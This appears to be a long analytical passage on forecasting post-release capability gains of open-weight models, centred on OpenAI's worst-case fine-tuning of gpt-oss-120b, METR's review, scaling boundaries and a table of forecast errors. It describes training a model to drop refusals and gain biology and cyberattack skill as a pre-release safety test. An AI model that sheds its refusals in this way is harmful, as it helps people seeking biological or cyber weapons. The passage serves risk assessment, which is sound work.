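Most of the measured errors in estimates for other open-weight models come from assuming that nobody would improve the models. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b is the best documented case of a developer estimating, before release, how capable others could make its model. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025 and described its tests in the study by Wallace and colleagues and in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

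### The simulated attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" level for each field it tracks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The released gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any field on OpenAI's tests, but those results did not show whether somebody else could train it to that level.

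Wallace and colleagues took a near-final version of the model and continued its reinforcement learning with the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High capability in that field and that more fine-tuning would hardly help.

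OpenAI assumed an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch but had relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The top of that range would cover training gpt-oss-120b itself, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and would cost about $9.5 million at the rental price in the capture-the-flag experiment. The assumed attacker therefore differs from a developer mainly in expertise. OpenAI put off estimating the cost of the fine-tuning.

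Wallace and colleagues also made a qualitative forecast. They expected their training to improve gpt-oss only in the fields it covered, without dramatic changes in general abilities, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

### Large gains in biology

OpenAI rewarded the biology version of the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it to search the web while reasoning. The training data combined public and internal biology datasets with browsing tasks used for Deep Research. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI's researchers note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

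Scores rose substantially on many of the tests. The released version had scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures, despite being trained for that task. Letting the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

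Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its access to a browser. Less of the gain therefore came from improvements in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by working in a laboratory, and worse on the other three internal biology tests. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on all four. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3 a 1.2-point lead on tacit knowledge, which is small enough that it could easily be chance.

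OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which also had a browser. OpenAI did not fine-tune any of the rival open models, so it underestimated their worst-case abilities. The comparison therefore overstates gpt-oss's lead over them, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

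### Almost no gain in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, college or unclassified difficulty. It had a terminal with standard hacking tools and a browser that could not open pages containing solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

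On that set, the model's pass@12 score, which allows twelve attempts, rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. OpenAI also ran the model in five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% without hints. According to the study, there was some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with them.

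Two further methods added no more than four points each. In one, they fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3. In the other, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best. They also estimated how far repeated attempts could go by fitting this curve:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10%, at least one of twelve attempts succeeds 72% of the time when α is 1, but only 31% of the time when α is 0.5, because the model keeps failing in the same way. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts would be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer, but not for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

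Wallace and colleagues say the gain in cybersecurity was small because what had helped in biology, removing refusals and browsing the web, helped little there. The model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, guessing the answer or dropping a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more security practice changed little.

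### An upper bound or a lower bound?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm that attackers could do. But OpenAI writes in the model card that the results on the professional security challenges "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

The model card's description is the more accurate one, because an attacker could do better than OpenAI's team. The study lists several reasons why one might:

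- The training data was fairly small. It covered cryptography puzzles well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The scaffolds were simple. Earlier research had got better results from agents that keep track of their progress and delegate tasks to other agents.
- Reinforcement learning may be a poor way to add knowledge. Further pre-training, for instance on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more.

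Wallace and colleagues did not quantify how much any of these might add. They suggested that an attacker might not gain anything quickly by training gpt-oss on extra biology text, because the model had lost little from being trained on less of it. That is some evidence against the third concern, but they did not test it by doing the extra training.

A worst-case estimate can also become outdated, because fine-tuning and scaffolding methods keep improving after the weights are public. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that, under fixed conditions, a test team can stand in for attackers if it is more skilled than they are. But a developer probably cannot assemble a team that stands in for the whole research community. Redwood Research proposes forecasting the improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests suits closed models,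 whose developers can still respond to a bad result.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its own account, which OpenAI had the right to approve under a nondisclosure agreement. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

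For the review, OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. The first results METR saw came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed model, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although METR's breakdown by category adds up to eight. Some of the changes improved the estimate. OpenAI added training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures, corrected a test that had overestimated scores, and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. It declined a recommendation to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests because it expected little further gain.

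METR marked six recommendations as urgent and considered five of them implemented. The sixth was for OpenAI to specify what result would lead it to rate a model High. METR reports that OpenAI first described a holistic judgment, then mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

This leaves the main conclusion hard to assess. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests without OpenAI rating it High, so beating an expert baseline was evidently not enough for that rating. The exception was ProtocolQA, one of the tests on finding mistakes in procedures, which METR therefore thought especially important. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so in practice the threshold for High was somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. On SecureBio's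 tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3. Outsiders can't tell whether an underestimate of five points would have changed OpenAI's decision.

METR notes that OpenAI's threat model also left out an ordinary way for open models to improve, which could make gpt-oss more dangerous. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could retrain the model heavily and publish the result, and others could then start from the improved weights.

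### What would have refuted the estimate?

Any later score above that of OpenAI's fine-tuned model would be a positive forecast error, but a small excess could be noise and would not affect the decision to release. The last column of the table gives results that would have cast serious doubt on the estimate. They are based on OpenAI's published baselines because its actual thresholds are secret.

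| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in 2025 | Later result that would count against the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Between 63% and 80% | Above 80%, the experts' consensus score |
| ProtocolQA, with written answers | Below 42%, the median expert's score | Above 54%, the higher of two expert baselines |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished laboratory procedures | Below 36.4% | Above 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert's score |
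| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points below o3 | Well above o3, also with twelve attempts |
| Cyber ranges | 0% without hints | Any of the five scenarios solved without hints |

To show that the estimate was too low, the later model would have to start from the gpt-oss-120b weights and cost no more than the assumed attacker could spend. It could use a teacher model that did not exist in August 2025, because the estimate would still have been too low as a forecast.

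As of December 2026, no outside fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b appears to have a published score on any of these tests. OpenAI has not released the tacit-knowledge questions, and it rewrote ProtocolQA for its own use. Several public tests, including WMDP's biology questions and BioLP-Bench (another test of finding mistakes in procedures), can't be used instead because OpenAI put them into the training data.

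The closest match comes from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for a model of Meta's own. Meta ran three of the four SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used:

| SecureBio test | Released gpt-oss-120b, tested by Meta (%) | Human experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 22 |
| Work with human pathogens | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 31 |
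| Molecular biology | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 33 |

These scores are for the released model, so they confirm that it was strong in biology but can't show how far outsiders could improve it. The estimate would also be hard to check, because with margins of error of 6 to 9 points, an outside fine-tune would need to beat OpenAI's version by roughly ten points on a single test for the difference to be reliable.

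In cybersecurity, Meta found that gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of Cybench's 40 challenges in up to ten attempts each. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, even with detailed guidance from Meta. Both results fit OpenAI's view that the model cannot complete long attacks. However, Meta saw several "soft refusals", in which the model described a strategy but did not carry it out, whereas Wallace and colleagues reported that it never refused such tasks. If Meta is right, further training could have made the released model more willing to carry out cybersecurity tasks too, though probably not by much, since OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse.

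Other security researchers have used gpt-oss-120b for comparison without improving it. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) compares it with fine-tunes of up to 20 billion parameters, which scored 7% to 14% above their own baselines on average. The benchmarks named in that comparison test knowledge of threats and the causes of vulnerabilities, so even if somebody had fine-tuned gpt-oss for them, its scores would be little guide to how it would do on the professional challenges.

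OpenAI's estimate therefore remains unchecked. People download the model millions of times a month and no one has published a refutation, which is slight evidence that the estimate is right. But anyone who built a dangerous version would have little reason to publish its scores.

### Why did OpenAegis gain so much more?

A year after OpenAI found almost no gain in cybersecurity for gpt-oss, OpenAegis raised Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym by 28.5 points through fine-tuning. This raises the question of whether OpenAI's team missed something, but it does not refute their estimate, because both the weights and the test were different.

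OpenAI's explanation, that gpt-oss was already a well-trained agent, can be only part of the reason. At release, gpt-oss scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached after seventeen months of outside work. But Qwen 3.5 was a well-trained agent too. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored even higher than gpt-oss on the same benchmark, and the much larger version behind OpenAegis still had a lot of room to improve in security.

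The starting score on the security test itself seems to matter more. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports fine-tuning three Qwen models and testing them on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks:

| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75 | 51.29 | 41.5 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07 | 50.07 | 21.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51 | 63.24 | 8.7 | 0.36 |

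The models started almost 45 points apart and finished within about 13 points of each other. A tester would have concluded that security fine-tuning adds little if they had picked Qwen3.8-27B, and that it adds a lot if they had picked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But gpt-oss did not start near the top of its test, so it had plenty of room to improve. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need hundreds of attempts per challenge to reach 50% on the professional set, the score they treat as the level of human professionals.

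OpenAI could probably gain less from its teacher model than OpenAegis could. Its example runs came from the precursor of o3, and o3 itself scored only 3 points above the fine-tuned gpt-oss. GLM 5.2, the teacher for OpenAegis, scored almost 14 points above Qwen 3.5. A better teacher can't fully explain OpenAegis's result, though, because OpenAegis also beat GLM 5.2 by a similar margin.

OpenAI's training data differed in kind from OpenAegis's. OpenAI used 264 contest puzzles, an ordinary number for the summer of 2025. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, from the same month as gpt-oss, drew its 486 training runs from 274 challenges. OpenAI had to test on harder puzzles than it trained on. Yang and colleagues trained OpenAegis on real vulnerabilities, and the training included the task that CyberGym sets. OpenAegis's result makes OpenAI's first stated limit,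 the lack of real-world flaws in its data, look more important.

The tests also measured different things. CyberGym supplies the source code and a description of the flaw, while a capture-the-flag challenge may provide very little information. Cyber-Zero's fine-tune gained only 9 and 12.5 points on the two harder capture-the-flag tests, much less than OpenAegis gained on CyberGym. OpenAI also counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, which hides improvements in reliability. If training raised a model's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 60% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts would rise only from 93% to almost 100%.

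The contrast probably comes mainly from the choice of test and the training data, and less from the teacher, but nobody has varied these one at a time. Researchers could train gpt-oss-120b on the data behind OpenAegis and run it on CyberGym before and after, with one attempt per task. Yang and colleagues say they are releasing their pipeline for this sort of study. If gpt-oss gained 20 points or more, OpenAI's finding that security training adds little would hold only for its own data and test.

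### Comparable estimates for other models

As of December 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's study of its Inkling models appears to be the only published case of another developer following OpenAI's example.

Meta considered the method for its Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, but left it out, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak because such a user could download an expert's fine-tune. Meta said it intended to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations. Its main argument was that the model generally scored no higher than other open models, so releasing it would add little risk. That argument holds only if fine-tuning would not improve this model much more than its rivals. The *Feyospace-v1* results show that this can be unsafe to assume, since the same kind of training added anywhere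 from 9 to 42 points.

Governments have tested some of the strongest open models from China. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models and measured how well Kimi K3 could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Tests like these provide much-needed independent starting scores, but they don't estimate how much fine-tuning could improve the models.

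Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release, but they would go further than OpenAI did and also test other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another one or editing its weights directly. Later researchers could check a worst-case estimate only if the developer also published the fine-tuned model's scores on at least one test that outsiders can run and that the developer had kept out of the training data.

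## How well does training compute predict the best later fine-tune?

OpenAI's worst-case test showed what its own team could get out of one model. A developer can also look at what outsiders have done with earlier models, which takes much less work because thousands of people have already fine-tuned them and published the results. If the performance of the best fine-tunes tracks something the developer knows before release, a curve fitted to past results can forecast how well the next model's best fine-tune will perform. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether pre-training compute predicts that performance.

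### Drawing a boundary

The data include about 5,000 results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face that used the same tests for every model until it closed in March 2025. They also include results for about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026 and evaluated with the same procedure.

Each data point pairs a model's score with the compute that went into pre-training its base model. All the fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B therefore have the same compute value, however much further training they received. For each test, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the upper edge of the scores:

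q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ is the same function as in capability indices. The curve rises from y₀ by at most L, and a and β set where it rises and how steeply. The value q is the capability boundary, the score that only 2% of post-trained models with that much pre-training compute should exceed.

One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B shows why the curve was not fitted to the maximum score. The model, which has "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on the hardest level of MATH. The next-best fine-tunes of the same base scored 36% and 8%. A real advance in fine-tuning would normally show up in several people's models, so a lone result may well come from leaked test questions.

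### Pinball loss and coverage error

Ordinary curve fitting penalises misses above and below the curve equally, which would put the curve through the middle of the scores. Quantile regression instead uses a lopsided penalty, the pinball loss. For a score y and a boundary q at the 98th percentile:

- if y is above q, loss = 0.98 × (y − q)
- if y is below q, loss = 0.02 × (q − y)

Suppose the curve is at 50%. A model that scores 60% adds 0.098 to the total loss, and one that scores 40% adds 0.002. One model above the curve counts as much as 49 models the same distance below it, so the curve with the lowest total loss leaves about 2% of the models above it.

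Pinball loss is good for choosing between curves but hard to interpret by itself. If every model scored 25 points below the boundary, the average loss would be 0.005, about what Zhang and colleagues report. Ordinary fine-tunes that score far below the boundary can account for most of the reported loss.

Coverage is easier to understand:

coverage error = share of models at or below the boundary − 0.98

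The boundary should be at or above the scores of 98% of new models, so if only 95 of 100 score at or below it, the coverage error is −3 points. The error can never exceed +2 points, because coverage can't go above 100%, but it can be far below zero. It depends only on how many models beat the boundary, so it would be the same whether the other five beat it by one point or by forty.

### How well the boundary held for later models

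Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, and each of the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next, comparing the sigmoid with three alternatives. The table gives the average size of the errors across the three pairs of periods and six benchmarks.

| Shape of the boundary | Coverage error, same period (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) | Pinball loss, next period |
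|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.0062 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.0050 |
| A more flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.0049 |

If coverage falls short by 2.2 points, 4.2% of new models beat the boundary, about twice the intended 2%. Some of the errors must have been shortfalls, because a boundary that is too high can't produce an average error above 2 points.

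The comparison with the constant probably understates how much compute helps prediction. This is because a single constant is far too high for small models, but its coverage error on those models can't exceed 2 points.

The results differed by test. The boundaries in this table come from a fit to all the periods together.

| Test | Boundary at 10^24 operations (%) | Next-period coverage |
|---|---|---|
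| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 82.8 | Too low in the earliest comparison |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0 | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.3 | Within 2 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9 | Too low, most clearly in the earliest comparison |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5 | Within 2 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | Within 2 points |

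The largest misses were concentrated in a few ranges of medium to high compute.

Testing on the following quarter covers only a short period. After three months, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had made only a small part of its eventual gain on software tasks. The newly tested models allow a longer check because some came out a year after the leaderboard closed. Their best scores were still below the leaderboard's boundaries on nearly every test, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

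Zhang and colleagues also tested the boundaries only at compute levels found in both periods. A developer about to release the largest open-weight model so far would have to extend the curve beyond the data, and these results don't show how well that works.

A boundary that moves has to be refitted, but this doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR, by testing models chosen to cover the whole range of compute.

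### From 3% to 94% in mathematics

In a separate analysis, they made the boundary depend on a model's size and release date instead of its compute:

log-odds(boundary) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 early in the data and 1 late. The last term lets the advantage of larger models change. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted boundary rose as follows:

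| Test | Earliest date (%) | Latest date (%) | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3 | 94 | 91 | 6.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 52 | 37 | 1.81 |

Larger models' advantage grew on both tests, with the coefficient on x rising from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Small models can now do very well on MATH, but larger ones still score clearly higher on MMLU-Pro.

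The two dates involve different base models, so the 91 points are not a gain made after release. Newer models of a given size have usually had far more pre-training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates that pre-training the first 13-billion-parameter Llama took 7.8 × 10^22 operations. Llama 3 8B is smaller but took 7.2 × 10^23, about nine times as many.

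The compute-based boundary for MATH rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at low compute, yet 13-billion-parameter models improved greatly. Both findings can be true if newer models of that size are at the high-compute end. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a 13-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 operations after about 13 trillion tokens.

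For a model like that, the compute-based fit gives a boundary of 54% on MATH, while the size-based fit gives 94% at the latest date. The comparison is rough because the two fits use different data and equations. Still, a forecast of 54% for early 2026 could have been about 40 points too low, even though the boundary's average coverage error was only 2.2 points.

### Better base models or better fine-tuning?

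The boundary can rise at a given level of compute because developers pre-train better base models or because people get better performance from existing ones. Only the gains from existing models count as post-release improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better fine-tuning and newer base models by splitting the models released after the leaderboard closed into two groups. One group used bases that were already on the leaderboard, and the other used new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They then compared both groups with the boundary from January to March 2025. If new fine-tunes of the old bases had risen above it, better fine-tuning would have been the likely cause.

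On most tests, neither group exceeded the boundary. The notable exceptions were on MATH and appear to come from the new families. This suggests that better base models are the main reason the mathematics boundary kept rising after March 2025, though Zhang and colleagues show the split in plots and give no separate coverage errors for the two groups.

The comparison could easily miss large gains from fine-tuning. R1 came out in the first month of the reference period, so that period may already include part of the jump from reasoning distillation. A fine-tune of a weak old base can also improve a great deal and still score below a boundary set by stronger bases. Zhang and colleagues chose many of the new models by their popularity on Hugging Face, and people seeking the highest mathematics scores had probably moved on to newer bases by then.

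Following one base model over time would be a cleaner test. The leaderboard has 167, 113, 156 and 197 models built on Llama 3 8B from the four periods. Each period's 98th percentile would be noisy because it would depend on only two or three models, but any clear rise would have to come from post-training.

### What the boundary misses about a single model

A boundary based on compute gives the same forecast for models trained with equal compute, even though such models can differ widely before anyone fine-tunes them. Ruan and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's Phi-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia 12B each took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations to pre-train. Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and 49% on the programming test HumanEval. Pythia 12B scores 26% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would earn, and 12% on HumanEval.

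Part of the difference arises because Phi-2's training data included text written by other models, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to produce that text. The estimate will therefore understate the compute behind a model pre-trained on a stronger model's output, and the forecast for that model will be too low.

Compute also seems to matter less for mathematics among the leading models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same curve to models tracked by Epoch AI, many of them closed, and found that scores rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on the hardest level of MATH.

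Somebody worried about misuse faces a further problem, because the boundary is a level that people should expect a popular model's best fine-tune to beat. If each fine-tune has a 2% chance of exceeding it and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n does so is

1 − 0.98^n

The chance that at least one fine-tune beats the boundary is about 50% for 35 fine-tunes and 98% for 200. Real fine-tunes of one model aren't independent, and a strong base will beat the boundary more often than a weak one, so these figures are only a guide.

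None of the six tests requires a model to work as an agent, either. Fine-tuning by outsiders has brought very large gains on software and security tasks, and a boundary for GPQA or MMLU-Pro has little bearing on those tasks.

### Predicting from test scores

Testing Phi-2 and Pythia readily shows the difference between them. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted a model's scores from its results on other tests instead of from its compute.

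They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests and applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. They then fitted:

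score on a new task = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three combinations, and h is the highest score the curve can reach. The fit sets the remaining numbers separately for each task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict how the other 30 would score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They left GSM8K out of the predictors and tested the predictions with ordinary prompting, chain of thought, and a majority vote over five answers. Predictions from test scores closely matched the stronger models' results and were more reliable than predictions from compute or size. Using the same approach, they predicted GPT-4's score on two sets of agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

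They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the models used to test them came out. Four months later, they compared the predictions with results from 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonable overall, though somewhat off for ordinary prompting. This is one of the few cases where researchers recorded numerical predictions about open-weight models in advance, but they predicted the effects of prompting and left fine-tuning for future work.

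*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested the method on 4,395 leaderboard models. For each of 19 BBH tasks, Kearns predicted the models' scores from their results on the other 18, or from their size alone. In each case, he fitted the method to the lowest 80% of scores on the task and tested it on the highest 20%.

| Predictor | Mean squared error on the highest 20% of scores |
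|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Kearns's own method | 1.16 |

The errors are on a stretched scale similar to log-odds, so they don't convert directly into percentage points. Predictions from other test scores were more accurate than predictions from size on all 19 tasks. Kearns's own method, which accounts for errors in the tests and for the effect of size, was more accurate still on average, but the difference from Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant. Its error also ranged from 0.09 on the easiest task to predict to 10.09 on the hardest, so a good average doesn't mean it predicts a particular skill well.

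A forecaster could combine the two approaches by fitting the 98th percentile of later fine-tunes to the base model's own test scores. Phi-2 and Pythia would then get different forecasts, and a developer could measure those scores before release.

### Predicting from trial runs

A developer can also fine-tune its model a little and extrapolate. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to the share of problems a model solves as training compute C grows. It can be written as:

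R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain, and B is the steepness. The paper checks the curve on 1,000 problems kept out of training and generally starts fitting only after about 1,500 hours of chip time.

Short trials predict the ceiling poorly. Suppose a model starts at 20% and B is 1. If its ceiling is 60% and C_mid is 2,000 chip-hours, it scores 28% after 500 chip-hours and 33% after 1,000. If its ceiling is 100% and C_mid is 4,500, it scores 28% and 35%. Ordinary noise would hide the difference between these early scores, but after 16,000 chip-hours the scores would be 56% and 82%.

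Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, faced this problem and predicted only the early part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. They trained small models (5 million to 1 billion parameters) on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pre-training loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of training. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster. When the researchers left out one run at a time, their equation predicted the missing run well, provided they supplied its measured loss. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

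Pre-training loss predicted the final score more closely than it predicted the score before reinforcement learning, so a model's score before reinforcement learning can be a misleading sign of its potential. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 3 8B. Repeated fine-tuning on the same examples raised both the model's score and its loss on unseen examples, and that loss correlated strongly with how much the model gained from later reinforcement learning. The paper recommends judging a model's potential by this loss or by pass@k with a large k, neither of which requires running reinforcement learning.

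In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a curve fitted to the first 30% of a model's training steps closely matched the rest of the run, and a curve based on smaller models matched a 72-billion-parameter model after light adjustment.

All these methods predict what more of the same training will do, but outsiders often change the training itself, as they did with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on software tasks. In April 2025, the SWE-smith team got 28.2% from 500 trajectories and 40.2% from about 5,000, a gain of 12 points for a tenfold increase. Extending that trend to the 13,000 trajectories in the second stage of NVIDIA's later dataset gives 45%, but training on them produced 55.7%. For NVIDIA's full set of about 313,000, the trend gives 62%, almost exactly the 62.2% that its model scored. That match is probably luck, since most of those trajectories came from a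 teacher that could not run any code. A forecaster in April 2025 would also have had to guess that someone would soon produce 300,000 trajectories.

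## How is a distribution of forecast errors built from these cases?

Fitting a curve to training compute takes thousands of scores on the same test, and nobody has that many for software agents or security. A developer with less data can use a simpler method, which is to collect the errors people would have made in forecasting how much earlier models would improve, sort them by size, and assume that the error for its own model will fall in the same range.

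### The procedure

1. **Define a case.** A case is one released model on one test. Its starting score, R, is the best that the developer's own published versions reached. Its later score, S, is the best single-attempt result that anyone got by training the model further.
2. **Fix the time horizon.** The example below allows twelve months from release and ignores anything later.
3. **Write down the pre-release estimate, F.** If the developer published none, F equals R, and the error is that of assuming no further gain.
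4. **Convert and subtract.** The error is ln(S / (1 − S)) − ln(F / (1 − F)). Where only compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are available, it is ln(actual CEG) − ln(forecast CEG), and a forecast of no gain has a CEG of 1. The two scales need separate distributions.
5. **Keep the sign.** A forecast that was too high gives a negative error.
6. **Group the cases by type of task.**
7. **Read off the quantiles.** Put the n errors in order, smallest first. For a bound that should hold with probability 1 − α, take the error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

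The requirement that a gain be at least twice its standard error to enter the record does not suit a distribution of forecast errors. It helps to decide whether a fine-tune worked, but here it would remove the smallest errors and raise every quantile.

### Eleven cases

| Task type | Released model | At release (%) | Best later result (%) | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 52.2 | 2.67 |
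| | Qwen3-32B | 23 | 59.4 | 1.59 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.6 | 64.0 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.5 | 79.7 | 2.99 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 69.0 | 2.53 |
| | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 43.1 | 0.62 |
| Security (CyberGym) | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters (OpenAegis) | 29.6 | 58.1 | 1.19 |
| | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1 | 50.1 | 0.89 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75 | 51.29 | 2.28 |
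| | Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5 | 63.2 | 0.36 |
| Security (NYU CTF Bench) | Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 13.5 | 1.15 |

Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek published a numerical forecast, so every error in the table is calculated by assuming a forecast of no further gain. The median error is 1.19, the value for Yang and colleagues' OpenAegis. By task type, the medians are 1.59 for software, 2.53 for mathematics and 1.15 for security.

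Some of these errors depend heavily on step 1 or step 2. The 62.2% that Ludwig and colleagues got from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came after seventeen months, and counting it would raise the error for that model to 3.08. The error for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 0.51 when the starting score is the 51.6% of Alibaba's own coding version, but it would be 1.84 with the general version's 22.0%. For Qwen2.5-32B, starting from the single run that scored 26.7% instead of an average of 16 attempts would lower the error from 2.99 to 2.38.

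gpt-oss-120b is missing from the table, although it has the best documented pre-release estimate of any open-weight model. OpenAI gave its conclusion as a category. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model's test scores could serve as F, but nobody has published a later score on the same tests to serve as S. Entering an error of zero would treat a missing measurement as a finding of no improvement.

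METR's experiment with GPT-4 is outside the sample because the model is closed, but it shows how much the measured gain depends on the starting point. METR's scaffolding added 0.36 in log-odds to the version OpenAI had already post-trained. The gain over the base model would have been about 2.5, including 2.10 from OpenAI's post-training.

### From a quantile back to a score

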